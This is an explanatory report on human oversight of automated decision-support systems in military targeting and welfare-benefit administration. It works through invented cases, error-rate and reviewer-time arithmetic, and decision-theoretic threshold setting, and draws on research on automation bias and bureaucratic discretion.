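# Human oversight of automated decision-support systems in military and public organisations

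## What decision-support systems do and where people check them

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and ranks, scores or recommends, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use such systems to find and prioritise targets and to plan attacks. Public agencies use them to assess eligibility for benefits and to flag claims that may contain fraud or error. Organisations commonly have people check what the software proposes. A reviewer is a person who checks a recommendation before it takes effect. Human oversight is the checking of individual outputs by a person with the power to reject them. Institutional oversight is control over whether and how an organisation uses the system. The organisation or others exercise this control through approval, audit, courts or legislatures.

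Software can produce recommendations faster than people can read them. Organisations therefore set standards in advance, such as a minimum score, a tolerated error rate or a daily target, and use them to decide most cases. The main question about human oversight is how much control people keep when a few of them check many cases handled this way.

### Software that recommends and software that acts

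Militaries had decision-support systems long before today's AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. In war, militaries now use these systems mainly for planning, targeting and evaluating attacks, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

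Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no single clean definition of AI-based military decision-support systems and described them by six functions. Such a system collects many kinds of data in one continuously updated store. It uses the store to produce information suited to a particular user, so a logistics planner sees which units will soon run short of ammunition and an air defender sees approaching aircraft. It lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates steps that carry out a decision, such as writing an order in the right format and sending it. It shares the store with other authorised users, and it exchanges data directly with existing systems so that nobody has to retype the data.

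A benefits agency's scoring tool may do little more than turn data into a score. When the software also automates the follow-up, very few steps separate a reviewer's approval from its effect. In the US military's Maven Smart System, a person's approval releases target information and firing orders to artillery units.

Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that the word "support" implies that a system helps the human decision-maker, when it can also diminish that person's role. Even a system that only sorts information influences its user, because a list of priorities determines what the user looks at first.

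*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), distinguishes the two kinds of system by who decides on each particular target. A person using a decision-support system makes that decision each time. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general and in advance, for example on a type of target, and the weapon then selects and attacks particular targets without further human intervention. If the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an autonomous weapon will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody accepts the mistake and acts on it.

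The draft definition of a UN expert group, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), takes the same approach. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target as the core of the definition. The UN group's text was still a draft in August 2026, when the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to weaken it. The same weapon can fall inside or outside the definition depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air-defence missile, which leaves the decision to engage with the operator in manual mode but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

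Civil administration has a similar boundary. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on European data-protection law, equates a decision based "solely" on automated processing with one that lacks meaningful human intervention, so a signature at the end of the process may not be enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and treats a process as in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. An agency therefore cannot tell from a system's specification alone whether it has decision support or automation, because that depends partly on how its reviewers behave.

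### One case in each of two organisations

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a system to look for overpayments. A cleaner who claims benefits reports her earnings every month. Her employer pays February's wages late, so she receives two months' pay in March. The system compares her declaration with payroll records, finds twice the income she declared, and gives the claim a score of 83 out of 100 for likely overpayment. A threshold is the score above which an organisation flags a case, acts on it or sends it to a reviewer. Managers have set it at 70, so the claim joins a queue, highest scores first. A caseworker opens the claim and sees the score, the two income figures and a draft letter that suspends payment. If he accepts, the system sends the letter and stops the money. The claimant can then appeal, first to another official, then to a tribunal.

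People can intervene at every one of these steps, with very different reach:

- At the data stage, a clerk can correct a record, and whoever chooses the sources can add the dates on which employers paid.
- Developers can change how much a mismatch in income adds to the score.
- Managers can move the threshold, which affects every later claim at once.
- A supervisor can reorder the queue, or add a sample of claims that scored below 70 and that no caseworker would otherwise see.
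- The caseworker can telephone the employer and then override the recommendation, that is, decide to depart from it.
- Before the action takes effect, a second official can hold the letter.
- On appeal, a tribunal can reverse the decision, though by then the claimant may have missed her rent.

The EDPS uses nearly this situation as an example, saying that a welfare system should recognise when income records conflict with declared income, and alert a person or hand the case over. In the same document, it warns against assuming that systems will do this, because software can register high uncertainty and still continue unless someone has built in a rule for handing over.

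The second invented organisation is a targeting staff at an army headquarters. Its work resembles an illustrative case in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The staff's system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts. Trucks gather every night at a large shed on the edge of a town, and the system rates the shed as a vehicle depot with 84 per cent confidence. The staff has set the threshold for listing targets at 80 per cent, so the shed appears on the ranked target list with the sources for the rating and an estimate of likely harm to civilians. A targeting analyst, the first reviewer, selects the shed and asks for strike options. The system matches available weapons to the target. A legal officer and the commander examine the proposal, the commander authorises it, and the order goes to a firing unit. Afterwards the staff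 assesses the damage.

The shed might be a bakery that receives flour at night because the roads are unsafe by day. An intelligence officer could spot this at the data stage by questioning a source, and the developers could design the score so that not every cluster of trucks counts as military. Senior staff could raise the threshold. Whoever manages the list could move the shed down until someone has taken a new image. The analyst can reject the target, the legal officer can object and the commander can refuse. The firing unit can still report a change and hold its fire. After a strike, there is no equivalent of the benefits claimant's appeal, which lets the agency leave some errors to a tribunal. Survivors may complain and an inquiry may change how the staff treats later targets, but neither undoes the strike, so the targeting staff has to find its errors beforehand.

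In both organisations, the threshold filters cases before the reviewer begins, so the caseworker never sees a claim that scored 69 and the analyst never sees a site rated at 79 per cent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise military systems in general because the software structures the choice before a person is involved.

### Approving, interrupting and auditing

People who oversee automated systems are commonly described as "in", "on" or "over" the loop. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

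Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The caseworker is a gate if the letter waits for their signature, and a switch if the system sends it at midnight unless they stop it. Baum and Laux treat these as different kinds of role, because doing nothing blocks the decision in the first case and lets it through in the second. An older scale of automation levels put the two arrangements side by side, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

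*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates a gate, where a person must approve each decision, as the strongest form of control. It is also the slowest, and under a heavy flow of cases reviewers start to rubber-stamp. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate provides no oversight if the person approves cases as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for someone who stands outside the decision process, ready and able to correct it. A caseworker who has to sign every letter and also watch for the system's mistakes holds both roles, which they regard as a design problem. The term is usually used more loosely and includes the caseworker's check if it is a real one.

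Monitoring with the power to step in takes less attention per case, but the person needs some signal that distinguishes bad outputs from merely unusual ones. Reviewing totals scales best but catches harm to individuals late. If the benefits agency audits its letters once a month, the audit can lead to a new threshold or a retrained model, but by then the cleaner has already lost her March payment. Baum and Laux observe that timing alone is not decisive. If the agency holds all its letters until someone has reviewed the batch, that person can still stop any of them.

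Organisations can combine these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch the system's aggregate behaviour and can redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who notices that late wages have caused false alarms all week can override each one and report the pattern to someone with the authority to change how the score is calculated.

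### Counting errors in 100 cases

Suppose the benefits agency runs 100 claims through its system and later establishes the truth about every one. The figures are invented.

| | Overpayment | Claim in order | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System flags the claim | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| System passes it over | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the proportion of all cases that are of the kind sought, is 10 in 100. The 12 correct claims that the system flagged are false positives, and the two overpayments it missed are false negatives. Although the system found eight of the ten overpayments and left 78 of the 90 correct claims alone, 12 of the 20 claims in the caseworkers' queue, or 60 per cent, are there by mistake.

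A lower base rate increases the share of flags that are wrong, even if the software performs exactly as before. Among 1,000 claims with only ten overpayments, the same system would flag eight of the ten and 132 correct claims, so 94 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Managers cannot solve this simply by adjusting the system, because missed overpayments and false alarms are linked. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note that a system set to catch more true cases will typically raise more false alarms.

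The caseworkers review the 20 flags from the table and reject eight, six that were wrong and two that were right. Their override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that they reject or change, is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. Their catch rate, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that they stop, is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, counting only flags. If the agency also counts the two missed overpayments, which never reached the queue, as wrong recommendations, the catch rate falls to 6 out of 14, or about 43 per cent.

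The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists both measures as indicators that an organisation might track, calling them "override frequency" and "error detection rate". The override rate is easier to get because an agency can calculate it from its own logs. To calculate the catch rate, the agency must know which recommendations were wrong. It can investigate cases afterwards, or it can use seeded errors, which are cases it knows to be wrong and places among real ones to see whether reviewers stop them. The override rate is a poor substitute for the catch rate. If the caseworkers had rejected the eight correct flags and accepted everything else, their override rate would still have been 40 per cent, but their catch rate would have been zero.

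### What people expect oversight to do

Various laws now require human oversight of automated decisions, but Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers rarely state what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles. For example, an organisation may keep a person in the process to preserve a job, to slow it down, or to show that the organisation has done something. Four expectations matter most for the benefits agency and the targeting staff.

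The most obvious hope is that reviewers will catch errors, including results that fit the data but reproduce an unfair pattern in them. Reviewers are also expected to weigh circumstances the data omit. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusion, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. The late wages and the flour deliveries are facts of this kind. However, an agency that treats every claim as an exception no longer treats similar cases alike.

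Organisations also want someone to carry responsibility for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A caseworker with 90 seconds per claim and no access to the employer's records lacks at least the time and the information.

Finally, oversight should give the affected person a hearing with someone who listens, gives reasons and can change the outcome. This is only partly for accuracy, since the cleaner may reasonably want to explain her March income to a person even if the system would have reached the right answer without her. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which works well for error-catching but does not adequately capture the value of being heard. The targeting staff cannot offer a hearing before a strike,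 so anything the people in the shed might have explained has to reach the analyst, the legal officer or the commander some other way.

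## What happens when fewer people check more cases

### Minutes per case

A simple formula gives the most time that reviewers can spend on each case:

minutes per case = 60 × reviewers × hours worked ÷ cases

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive in an eight-hour day. An organisation with 2,000 staff can spend 16 hours of one person's time on each case, while one with 20 staff can spend only 9.6 minutes. A thousand cases a day is realistic in a war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

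The table shows the consequences if a full check, in which the reviewer goes back to the original sources, takes an hour.

| Reviewers | Time available | Minutes per case | Cases that can have a full check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 8 hours | 960 | 1,000 |
| 125 | 8 hours | 60 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 8 hours | 9.6 | 160 |
| 20 | 1 hour | 1.2 | 20 |

Twenty reviewers can fully check 16 per cent of the day's cases. The threshold in effect determines the outcome of the other 84 per cent.

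Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day and its system flags one in five. Nobody opens the other 800, and the agency's 20 caseworkers can fully check only 160 of the 200 flagged claims each day. The agency can act on the remaining 40 by score alone, or leave them waiting, in which case the backlog reaches 800 claims after 20 working days. Managers can also raise the threshold until the system flags only 160 claims a day. The number of caseworkers would then have determined the threshold, and a claimant who scored just above the old one would no longer be investigated.

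An agency can make its review time per case look better by counting only the cases that reach a reviewer. In one day, twenty caseworkers have 48 minutes for each of the 200 flagged claims, which sounds nearly adequate, but only 9.6 minutes per claim when all 1,000 are counted. Anyone judging the agency's oversight should therefore ask which cases it counted.

The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable, which they often are not. If the targeting staff's one commander must authorise 1,000 targets in eight hours, the commander has an average of 29 seconds for each, however many analysts prepared them.

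### What the comparison of 20 with 2,000 counts

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the earlier one had drawn on more than 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later summarised this as "20 do the work of 2,000". They see room for savings on the same scale in other staff work, such as resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning air missions.

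Both numbers cover whole targeting staffs, and software took over much of what the larger staff did. Without Maven, according to Probasco, people manually collect and process the data, seek permission and match munitions to targets. Maven highlights images for analysts, then passes each request from them to the decision-makers, to the firing units and back to the analysts who examine the damage. Many of the 2,000 may never have reviewed a target, and the 20 may have as much time for judgment as their predecessors had. The 16 hours and the 9.6 minutes therefore illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure how long anyone in either headquarters spent checking a target.

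Some checking probably disappears along with the clerical work, though it is hard to measure how much. An officer who copies coordinates out of a report may notice that the report is three months old. No organisation chart lists this as review, so a manager who automates the copying may not realise that the check needs replacing.

Army leaders hope to go further. Probasco describes their vision of firing units that make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Nobody can question an intelligence source that quickly, so the decisions can be sound only if someone has already checked the data and the software's settings.

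### What a second and a third reviewer add

A large staff can check the same case more than once. Suppose that reviewers work independently and each catches 70 per cent of wrong recommendations. Of 100 wrong recommendations, the first reviewer misses an average of 30. A second misses 30 per cent of those, which leaves nine, and a third reduces the number to 2.7.

The multiplication is valid only if a reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that colleagues have missed than any other error. Suppose all three reviewers rely on the same outdated record, and each misses the 30 errors that cannot be detected from it. The second and third reviews then catch no additional errors. Many real cases lie in between. If 20 errors cannot be detected from the record and each reviewer also misses, at random, one in eight of the other 80, each still misses 30 on average. Three reviewers together miss slightly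 more than 20, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the number below 20.

On the targeting staff, the analyst, the legal officer and the commander may all read the same rating of the shed. If that rating rests on the mistaken assumption that trucks at night are military, their three approvals are worth little more than one. An intelligence officer who asks a source in the town what the trucks carry adds a separate check. In the benefits agency, a supervisor who rereads the payroll match adds much less than a caseworker who calls the employer.

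Reviewers also influence one another. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites research in which groups exaggerated a bias their members shared and people made less effort when working together. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will check the case afterwards may catch fewer than 70 per cent of the errors.

Repeated checks also take scarce reviewer time. In 160 hours a day, the 20 reviewers can check 160 cases once or 53 cases three times. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and the reviewers are independent, single checks stop about 11 errors a day and triple checks about five. A benefits agency that lets unchecked cases go ahead would therefore do better to check more cases once. A targeting staff that holds every unchecked target has reason to check fewer targets three times each. It would approve about five wrong targets a day with single checks and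 about one a week with triple checks, though triple checks would also mean striking far fewer targets.

### Discretion before automation

Officials did not always give each case proper attention even before computers arrived. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, described judges in the lower courts of big American cities who faced tens of thousands of cases a year and had no time to form a full picture of each one. They set bail and passed sentence without an adequate hearing, and clearing the docket became the main objective. Police officers and teachers also took shortcuts, which saved time and eased their worry about whether they had decided well.

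*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) developed this into a theory of public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may write the rules for a benefit, but an applicant's experience of it depends on how the welfare office handles a full waiting room. Lipsky did not think managers could simply abolish this discretion, because many situations are too complicated for instructions and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartial treatment.

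Lipsky's examples show that discretion can do both harm and good. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, Boston's housing authority required staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to protect their usual clients, elderly poor whites in the better projects, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Doctors in veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if those patients were awaiting admission, so they listed people as awaiting admission whom they seem never to have meant to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment, such listings at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months.

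### How control moves to the people who design the system

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced what happened to this discretion when Dutch agencies automated student grants and traffic fines.

Student grant officials originally knew many of the students. They estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less, on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department refused a student a grant after seeing him arrive by car. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating each step forced the agency to standardise the step before it, because a printed template needs fixed categories, which in turn need fixed data. By the early 1980s officials were still formally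 responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

In a system-level bureaucracy, staff build, maintain and link the systems, and no longer handle individual cases except through help desks and complaints. Dutch traffic enforcement moved in this direction after 1990, when cameras and a central computer took over most of the work of police officers, prosecutors and judges on ordinary speeding cases. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing, but the new law fixed the fine regardless of the circumstances.

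Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handled the rest, which the systems selected. The tax system used fraud-risk rules to select returns, and the child-benefit system set aside possible frauds and cases with foreign elements for which it lacked data. The systems' designers therefore influence even the decisions that officials still make. An official who receives only suspected frauds also loses familiarity with ordinary cases.

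In the agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, managers also stop overseeing the official's reasoning in each case and check the quantity of output instead. Lipsky had earlier described how such counts change the way people work. When an employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed, they turned to clients who were easy to place. Police officers met a month's quota of traffic tickets in a day, and housing inspectors raised their totals by spending less time in each building. A caseworker whose supervisor counts completed reviews has a similar reason not to telephone the employer, since the call takes time and does not add to the total.

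Designers also make policy when they turn a law into software, because they have to define vague terms and decide which databases to link. Designers translated the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that designers have inherited the role that Lipsky gave to caseworkers, but with wider reach. A designer's reading of "income" affects every claimant, rather than only those one caseworker handles.

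Bovens and Zouridis studied only two cases, and confined their claims to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. They did not extend those claims to policing or teaching, and an army targeting staff differs even more from their examples because a commander must still authorise each strike. Their account of selection nevertheless fits an analyst who works down a list ranked by settings that other people chose. Zouridis and colleagues add that later research only partly confirmed the original thesis. Some officials still steer outcomes through the way they enter information, and one Dutch study found that automation had hidden the discretion of operational staff without removing it. A manager who assumes that the software has made every decision uniform may therefore be wrong, and will find it harder to discover the mistake.

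### The case for rules over discretion

The shift to software also has strong defenders. Coglianese and Lai ask whether an automated system does better than the officials it would replace, and the officials' record is poor. People tire, forget, and favour information that confirms what they already believe. American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. Engstrom (2024) reports in *The Automated State* that some officials who decide US disability claims grant 10 per cent of them and others 90 per cent, which suggests that a claimant's chances depend heavily on which official decides the claim. Bovens and Zouridis worry about the shift, but acknowledge that a computer's decision will not depend on whether an official saw a student arrive by car.

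A written rule is also easier to control, in some ways, than the private habits of 500 caseworkers. Legislators, courts and claimants can read it, argue about it before it applies to anyone, and test it on past cases. Coglianese and Lai point out that designers of a learning algorithm must state its goal with mathematical precision, which exposes choices that officials could otherwise leave vague. If the system turns out to be biased, changing one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large number of people.

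Software may also predict better than people. Coglianese and Lai cite a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42 per cent with no change in crime, or reduce crime substantially without jailing more people. This projection assumes that decisions follow the algorithm, so judges who only receive its scores may not achieve the same result. Still, if the projection is right, many people are in jail only because judges misjudged their risk.

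Automation can reverse the usual roles, so that people make the decisions and software checks them. Engstrom describes a tool at the US Social Security Administration that looks for errors in the draft decisions of the agency's judges.

A half-automated arrangement may combine the weaknesses of manual and fully automated decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system, a program that applies coded legal rules, supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. As a safeguard, many organisations have an official accept or reject what the computer proposes. Bovens and Zouridis call this arrangement a screen-level bureaucracy and, given the Dutch findings, suspect that it may be the "third-best option".

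### Why a written rule can still escape control

The case for rules depends on someone being able to find and change them. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. The programs were old, and programmers had added to them for years. Past decisions were also hard to undo. If an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, staff could not delete the code, only attach a note that it was wrong. Other agencies used the same data for their own decisions, so an error could reach agencies that the correction did not.

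Systems built on simple rules can fail too. Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits wrongly accused thousands of people and gave them only a few days to respond. Engstrom groups it with systems made of ordinary if-then steps, which someone could have printed out and followed without knowing how to program. He sees the greater danger in the many small agencies that buy or build crude tools and lack the expertise to oversee them. He adds that individual appeals do little to repair a fault in the system as a whole, since claimants may win their cases while the rule that harmed them continues to apply to everyone who did not appeal.

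A consistent rule repeats its mistakes, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it applied one faulty income calculation to many welfare recipients. A careless caseworker harms fewer people, but the harm is scattered and may never form a visible pattern. A repeated error is easier to detect but does more damage until someone detects it. Whether the rule does more harm than the caseworker therefore depends on how quickly the organisation checks for errors and how soon it can act on them.

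Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that treating similar cases alike conflicts with responding to each person's circumstances, however good the software is. Lipsky called this conflict the "essential paradox" of officials' work. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight, and regards adding a reviewer as an attempt to get both consistency and flexibility. But a reviewer cannot remove the conflict. Two claimants with the same facts may receive different decisions if caseworkers often override the score, while if caseworkers almost never do, an unusual claimant faces the same rigid rule as without a reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public approves its use.

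### When to rely on a rule and when on a person

The defenders of rules are right when cases are numerous and similar, the data contain the facts that matter, and the agency can state precisely what it wants. The agency must also be able to learn which decisions were wrong, change the rule, and reopen the decisions already made under it. Setting a fixed payment by a child's age comes close to meeting these conditions. Having an official study each child would add cost and inconsistency with very little benefit.

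Discretion is worth the inconsistency it brings when the decisive fact is missing from the record, when the law requires officials to weigh conflicting aims, or when nobody could have foreseen the situation. The reviewer also needs time to look for that fact and a source other than the one the software used. Without these, the organisation accepts the inconsistency of human judgment for little benefit.

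The two invented cases need different remedies. Employers often pay late, so the cleaner's double wage in March is a common and predictable problem. The best remedy is to give the system the dates on which employers paid, which corrects the error for every such claimant, including those who would never have complained. Flour deliveries at night are much harder to anticipate. A rule that excluded bakeries would help only if the staff already knew which buildings were bakeries, and they did not, so someone has to ask about that particular shed before the strike.

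Agencies can also let claimants request human review, rather than relying only on the score to select cases. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when a rule produces a plainly unjust result, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess anyone's situation on request. This guarantee helps people whose cases the software would have treated as routine, but it does less for those who do not know that an error has occurred or cannot face the procedure. Zouridis and colleagues found that Dutch agencies relied on citizens to report mistakes in their data, although the process for correcting them did not always work.

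If neither set of conditions holds, moving the threshold will not help. A targeting staff with unreliable data and 160 hours of reviewers' time should put forward at most 160 targets a day, and fewer if each needs more than one check. An army may consider this too slow, but any targets beyond that limit would go ahead unverified.

Good rules can also free up time for judgment. Suppose late wages cause 60 of the benefits agency's 200 daily flags. Once the agency corrects the data, 140 flags remain, and the same 20 caseworkers can give each one a full hour and have 20 hours left, which they could spend on a sample of the claims that the system never flagged.

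## Choosing the measures and thresholds, and who may change them

When a system decides most cases by score, whoever sets the threshold affects more cases than any reviewer does. Decision theory offers a simple way to set the threshold if someone can say how bad each kind of error is.

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose the benefits agency's system gives each claim a probability p of being fraudulent. Acting on the claim does harm if the claim is honest, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. The agency should act when leaving the claim alone would cost more, which is the case when

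p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

The harm an error does depends on what the agency does once a claim passes the threshold. Opening a review takes an hour of a caseworker's time and may worry the claimant, but it does not stop her payments. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for opening a review is 0.1. An agency that uses the same threshold to open reviews and to suspend payments has probably set it wrongly for at least one of them.

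The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of 0.8 implies that a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. If the targeting staff struck everything their system rated at 80 per cent or more, they would be treating a strike on a bakery as four times as bad as leaving a vehicle depot alone. Few officers would agree to that ratio in writing. The staff would also be applying the same ratio to a shed in an empty field and to one beside a block of flats.

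All this assumes that the score is a real probability, and many scores are not. Of the 20 claims that scored above 70 in the agency's sample of 100, only eight were overpayments, so a score of 70 cannot have meant a 70 per cent chance. Before using the formula, the agency has to check what proportion of past claims at each score were overpaid, and it has to check again when the base rate changes.

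### Whose costs count

Wrongly suspending a claimant's benefits can make her miss her rent, while failing to suspend payments that should stop loses taxpayers' money. How to weigh these harms against each other is a political judgment that statistics cannot settle. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, even if nobody discusses it. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5, for example, treats the two errors as equally bad.

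As its defenders argue, software can at least make the choice explicit. Engstrom gives the example of work on selecting US tax returns for audit, in which the models formally represent the trade-off between efficiency and fairness.

People outside the agency may still be unable to challenge the cost ratio. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Engstrom explains that later cases extended this protection to nearly all enforcement decisions, and expects almost any lawsuit against an algorithm that picks enforcement targets to fail. Under US law, a person can contest the final penalty but hardly ever the ratio that put her in the queue, so the agency itself or the legislature has to control the ratio.

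### How a staffing limit can set policy

Take a larger benefits agency that receives 100,000 claims a month, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its managers are choosing between two thresholds for sending claims to a caseworker.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of frauds flagged (sensitivity) | 90% | 70% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Frauds flagged | 1,800 | 1,400 |
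| Honest claims flagged | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| All claims flagged | 6,700 | 3,360 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 27% | 42% |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 600 |

The higher threshold halves the queue. With it, the agency investigates 2,940 fewer honest claimants but misses 400 more frauds, or about one more missed fraud for every seven needless investigations it avoids. The lower threshold is better if a missed fraud is more than about seven times as bad as a needless investigation.

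Suppose this agency also has 20 caseworkers, and a full check takes an hour. In a month of 21 working days they have 3,360 hours, exactly enough for the higher threshold. A manager who chooses it for that reason has unintentionally decided how much missed fraud to accept. That decision may be reasonable. But the choice never reached the minister, who might have paid for more caseworkers or accepted a shorter check after seeing both columns.

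The monthly report will show that the proportion of flags that turned out to be fraud rose from 27 to 42 per cent, which looks like an improvement. It will not show the 400 additional missed frauds, because no caseworker opened those claims. Managers with spare staff can make the opposite mistake by lowering the threshold to keep caseworkers busy, which leads to more investigations of honest people.

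### Which cases reach a reviewer

An agency can sanction a claim, leave it alone, or send it to a caseworker for review. Assume that a missed fraud counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful sanction as 9 and a review as 0.3, and that the reviewer always finds the truth. Leaving a claim alone then has a higher expected loss than reviewing it once the probability of fraud, p, exceeds 0.3. Sanctioning it automatically has a higher expected loss than reviewing it until p reaches about 0.97. Claims between these two values should therefore go to a caseworker. If the law requires a person to approve every sanction, only the lower limit applies. The range of claims worth reviewing shrinks when reviewers are less reliable.

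Many organisations follow a rougher version of this rule and send people the outputs the software is uncertain about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested such a rule using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran the model in eight reasonable configurations, which differed, for instance, in whether the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first. The configurations were almost equally accurate, at 68.2 to 70.3 per cent when measured against labels from human coders. Yorke then applied to all of them a hypothetical rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. The rule flagged 11 outputs (0.9 per cent) in one configuration and 492 (41 per cent) in another.

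The rule was useful in some configurations. In the default one, it flagged 36 per cent of outputs for review, and the rest were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent for all outputs. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, almost every score was close to one, including those for wrong labels, and the unflagged outputs were hardly more accurate than the flagged ones. This may be partly an artefact, because the procedure sometimes took the score from a point before the final answer. But an agency could easily make the same mistake while still having a written policy that people check uncertain outputs.

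Reviewing only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would not have been enough either, because all eight gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders labelled differently. Yorke studied one model and one task, and some of the human labels are debatable, so these percentages will not carry over to benefit claims. The study does show that a fixed threshold can produce very different amounts of review when the prompt changes.

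An organisation therefore needs to send some cases to a reviewer regardless of their score. These can include all cases with severe consequences, all cases with missing or conflicting records, and a random sample of everything else. The sample takes a lot of work for what it finds directly. In the larger agency, the higher threshold leaves 96,640 claims unflagged, of which 600 are frauds, so a caseworker would open about 160 of them to find one fraud. But without the sample, the agency cannot estimate how many frauds it misses and can only guess at the figures in the left-hand column of the table.

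### When people work to the number

A score usually measures a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for what the organisation wants to know. The benefits system measures a mismatch between two income figures, but the agency wants to know about overpayment or fraud, which are also different from each other. The army's system treats trucks at night as a sign of military use. Raising the threshold does not fix a bad proxy, because a stricter setting might only select the sheds with the most trucks, and those could include the biggest bakeries.

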